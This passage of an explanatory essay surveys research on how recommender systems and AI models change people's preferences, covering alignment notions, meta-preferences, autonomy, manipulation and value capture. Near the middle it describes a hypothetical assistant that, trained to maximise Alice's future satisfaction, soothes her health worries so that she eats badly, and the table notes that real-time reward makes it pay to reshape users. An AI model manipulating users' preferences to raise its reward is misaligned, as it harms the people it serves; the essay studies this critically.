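This is the probability that action *a* will turn situation s and state of mind θ into s′ and θ′. The researchers call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The cases of Lena, Tom and Bob are all normatively ambiguous, so the designers must decide whose judgement counts.

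### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

The researchers compared eight answers. The third column applies each to the invented figures, assuming that Lena and Tom would have kept their old preferences if the system had done nothing.

| Notion of alignment | Which preferences count | Result for Lena and Tom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those they hold at each moment | Change them | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
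| Final reward | Those they hold at the end | Change them | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those they hold at the start | Leave them alone | People can get stuck with old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | Leave them alone | The system can't help people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those they hold at each moment, but the system may not alter how these develop | Leave them alone | Often only inaction qualifies |
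| Myopic reward | Those they hold now, for the next step only | Leave them alone | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to pick the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those they could come to have | Leave them alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

Even the notions that seem safest can permit unwanted influence. A myopic system, for example, would keep choosing clickbait, because clickbait gets an immediate response and disappoints people only later. Judging by someone's initial preferences can also go wrong. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. If an AI assistant pushed him into it, he would hate the life. A system that maximised his initial reward would push him anyway and keep him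 writing, miserably, for an ambition he no longer had.

Under unambiguous desirability, a system may influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the designers choose one for which no alternative scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. Under Lena's original tastes, ten weeks of jazz scores 20 and ten weeks of pop scores 50, so the service may not convert her to jazz, however grateful she would be. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that this rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and his co-authors recognise the problem and reply that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

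They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it. People do this partly by knowing things that aren't in the numbers, such as how a change came about and what the friend thinks of it.

### What they would have wanted otherwise

The penalty on preference shifts compared users' tastes with a baseline, an estimate of what those tastes would otherwise have been. To use this comparison as a moral standard, we have to specify what the baseline leaves out. If only Tom's app had never existed, he might have spent his evenings on a rival's app and ended up much the same. By that baseline the app hardly changed him, and since the same would be true of each rival, nobody would be responsible for how he spends his evenings. If no such apps existed, he might have joined a choir, and by that baseline the app changed him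 a great deal.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence as any departure from how preferences would have developed if the system had taken no action. The researchers admit that it is hard to specify what counts as inaction for a real system, and they advise extra caution where this is hardest to specify.

Even a perfect baseline would only measure how much a system changed someone. Without her service, Lena would probably have kept listening to pop, so by most baselines it changed her as much as the app changed Tom. Preferences that develop without a recommender also aren't always better, since Tom might have taken up gambling if he had never used the app.

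### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that designers can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones using baselines and causal analysis alone. They also need to know people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which preferences to have or how those may change. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes she didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as to miss out on fewer dishes. People also care about how their tastes change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by trying new things but object to a company instilling the same taste in her.

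This standard can separate the two cases. The service helped Lena if she had long wanted to broaden her taste, while the app worked against Tom if he had wanted to keep his evenings free. But Lena may have had no opinion about becoming a jazz fan, in which case her meta-preferences neither support the change nor count against it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This would require predicting the change reliably, which companies don't appear able to do. Being asked before every song could also become tedious.

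Ashton and Franklin concede the more serious problem that a system might also change people's meta-preferences. They expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences, since a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But Carroll and his co-authors describe how a system might change them. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, gets better results by soothing her worries about health than by encouraging good habits, so she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

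Contented Tom may be in Alice's position. We could appeal to the meta-preferences he had before he installed the app, but that would again judge him by his earlier self. People sometimes have good reason to revise their meta-preferences, for instance when someone stops being ashamed of liking romantic novels.

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on influence instead of a single test. Under one, *reflective endorsement*, influence fails if the person, judging by her final preferences, would rather things had gone some other way that was readily available. The app's influence on Tom would pass, because he ends up content. Another limits the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The months in which Tom still minded would count against the app, even if he later stopped minding. However, an app that changed him quickly would cause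 less conflict than one that took a year, and a piano pupil who struggles against laziness experiences a lot of conflict even though her goal is worthwhile.

### Becoming oneself, or someone else

Brown judges recommender systems by whether they help people be authentic, and he focuses on two parts of authenticity. *Volitional alignment*, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, means acting on desires that a person endorses on reflection. *Self-understanding* means knowing what one is like and what one wants.

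Brown thinks current systems undermine volitional alignment because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people endorse. If Tom watches all evening and wishes he hadn't, his actions don't match the desires he endorses.

Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Lena's service may have shown her something about her taste that her pop-loving friends never would have. Brown adds that too much control could prevent such discoveries, since House would probably not have asked for that playlist.

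But people can also draw the wrong conclusion from a feed. In one of Brown's examples, a system keeps showing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women to Farah, a progressive Muslim in London, mainly because of where she lives. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sets out to spend more time with progressive friends and less with her conservative relatives. The system has changed her goals without persuading her of anything in the posts. Brown proposes that systems explain how "people like you" are like you, although he notes that engineers can't yet do this for the most sophisticated systems.

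Contented Tom is again the hard case, because he endorses how he spends his evenings. Brown could reply that the desires a person endorses should fit a life in which that particular person would flourish. That may well be right, but someone then has to judge what flourishing means for Tom, and his own opinion no longer settles it.

### Whether he could stop for a good reason

Friends, parents and chance shape everyone's tastes, and we don't usually think this takes away our autonomy. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, therefore reject the idea that outside influence is wrong in itself. They distinguish two kinds of theory about what makes a person autonomous.

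According to *internalist* theories, people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognise as their own. Lena and contented Tom both qualify. Manipulation is a problem for these theories because someone can identify completely with a motive that another person planted.

*Externalist* theories say that people are autonomous when they can recognise good reasons and act on them. Suppose Tom has an exam in the morning, knows that he should revise, and watches until two anyway. He isn't responding to reasons, however content he feels. Lena is responding to them when she turns off the jazz because she needs to work. This seems the most useful test so far, because we can use it to distinguish Lena from Tom without first deciding which tastes are really theirs.

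One difficulty with the test, as Bonicalzi and colleagues note, is that externalist theories struggle to distinguish influences that destroy autonomy from ordinary causes of behaviour without being arbitrary. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. If Tom lives alone, has no exam and would stop at once if a friend rang, watching videos for four hours may be a reasonable way to spend an evening. In that case, perhaps the app hasn't wronged him and we just disapprove of his taste.

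Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A website designed to trick its visitors violates that right even if they are too experienced to fall for it. By the same reasoning, a company that deliberately exploits its users' weaknesses may wrong them without changing their preferences.

### Influence that people can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) focus on how the influence works. As Brown summarises their account, manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's ends. They discuss a leaked Facebook strategy document claiming that the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Advertisers could then have reached them at those moments.

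On this account, Tom's app manipulates him if it secretly saves its most gripping clips for when he is tired or lonely, whether or not he ends up content. We can judge this without knowing which of his preferences are real. Lena can't see how her service picks songs either, but it hasn't manipulated her if it doesn't exploit a weakness. We would be less comfortable saying this if the service had promoted jazz because the recordings were cheaper, even though her new taste would be the same.

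Defining manipulation as hidden influence may excuse companies too easily. Ashton and Franklin side with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who think influence can be manipulative even when it isn't hidden. Tom may have read three articles about how his app works and still be unable to put it down, and the company shouldn't be able to right that wrong by publishing another article. A system may also learn a person's weak points during training without anyone at the company having looked for them, which makes it harder to identify a manipulator. I don't think that excuses a company that finds out and carries on, but the wrong then looks more like negligence.

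### Wanting only what is on offer

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), examined another way contentment can be misleading. In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for cases like this, in which people unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible.

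If Tom's friends have stopped inviting him out, and he now believes he never enjoyed their company, his contentment is poor evidence that his evenings suit him. Lena's case looks different because the service added to the music she knew. But if it had also stopped playing folk songs, and she had come to think she never cared for them, that part of the change would look like sour grapes. A recommender can produce this effect without forbidding anything, because people may forget options they no longer see.

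Kanwal and Tran note that feminist and critical race scholars have similarly refused to take preferences formed under inequality at face value. But adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A footballer who gives up hope of turning professional and comes to prefer coaching isn't deceiving himself. An observer may find it hard to tell his change of heart from the fox's. Offering the missing option again would help, since Tom might gladly accept an invitation. But if he declined, he might have found out what he likes or just settled into a habit.

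### When a score becomes the goal

Most of these standards concern what people like or want in the moment. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes more directly how their goals can change. *Value capture* has three conditions:

- A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- The surroundings offer a simpler version of those values, often a number.
- The simple version, exactly as given, comes to dominate the person's decisions in that part of life.

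Nguyen opens with a couple on holiday in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. He also mentions people who join Twitter to have fun and meet others but end up trying to maximise likes and followers.

A person can use a number or respond to incentives without having her values captured. She can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of a magazine's rankings of American law schools. Schools that fell lost donations and applicants, so administrators had to pursue a higher rank even if their own values stayed the same. Many prospective students, by contrast, seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake, and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education. The study is good evidence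 that a published ranking can affect people's goals, but it doesn't concern recommender systems.

Lena's love of jazz isn't value capture, since she isn't pursuing any measure of it. But suppose her service counts the days in a row she has played jazz, and she starts leaving it on in an empty room to keep the streak going. That is value capture, because the streak has replaced enjoying music as her goal. Tom's long evenings aren't value capture unless he is watching for the sake of some score. The account therefore doesn't cover the kind of compulsive use that worries most critics.

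Someone might object that Lena chose not to switch off the counter. Nguyen agrees that value capture is often voluntary, and that people buy step counters because the numbers motivate them. He complains that they have stopped working out their values for themselves and instead take them "off the rack". How much this matters surely varies. A man who would otherwise get no exercise may gain more from a crude step target than he loses, and Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes worth the loss.

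A recommender system can make people care more about a score, such as a view count, by rewarding high scores with attention. For example, a woman who posts videos to teach people to cook, on an app that shows popular videos to more viewers, might make her lessons shorter and louder. If she does this to reach more learners, and would stop if they were learning less, she is responding to an incentive. But if she keeps chasing views after noticing that nobody is learning, getting views has become her goal.

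She may not realise it. Nguyen describes *application capture*, in which people keep stating their old values but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to them. She would sincerely say in a survey that she wants to teach cooking, and then check her view count to see how well she had taught. To detect the change, a researcher would have to see what she did when a better lesson was going to get fewer views.
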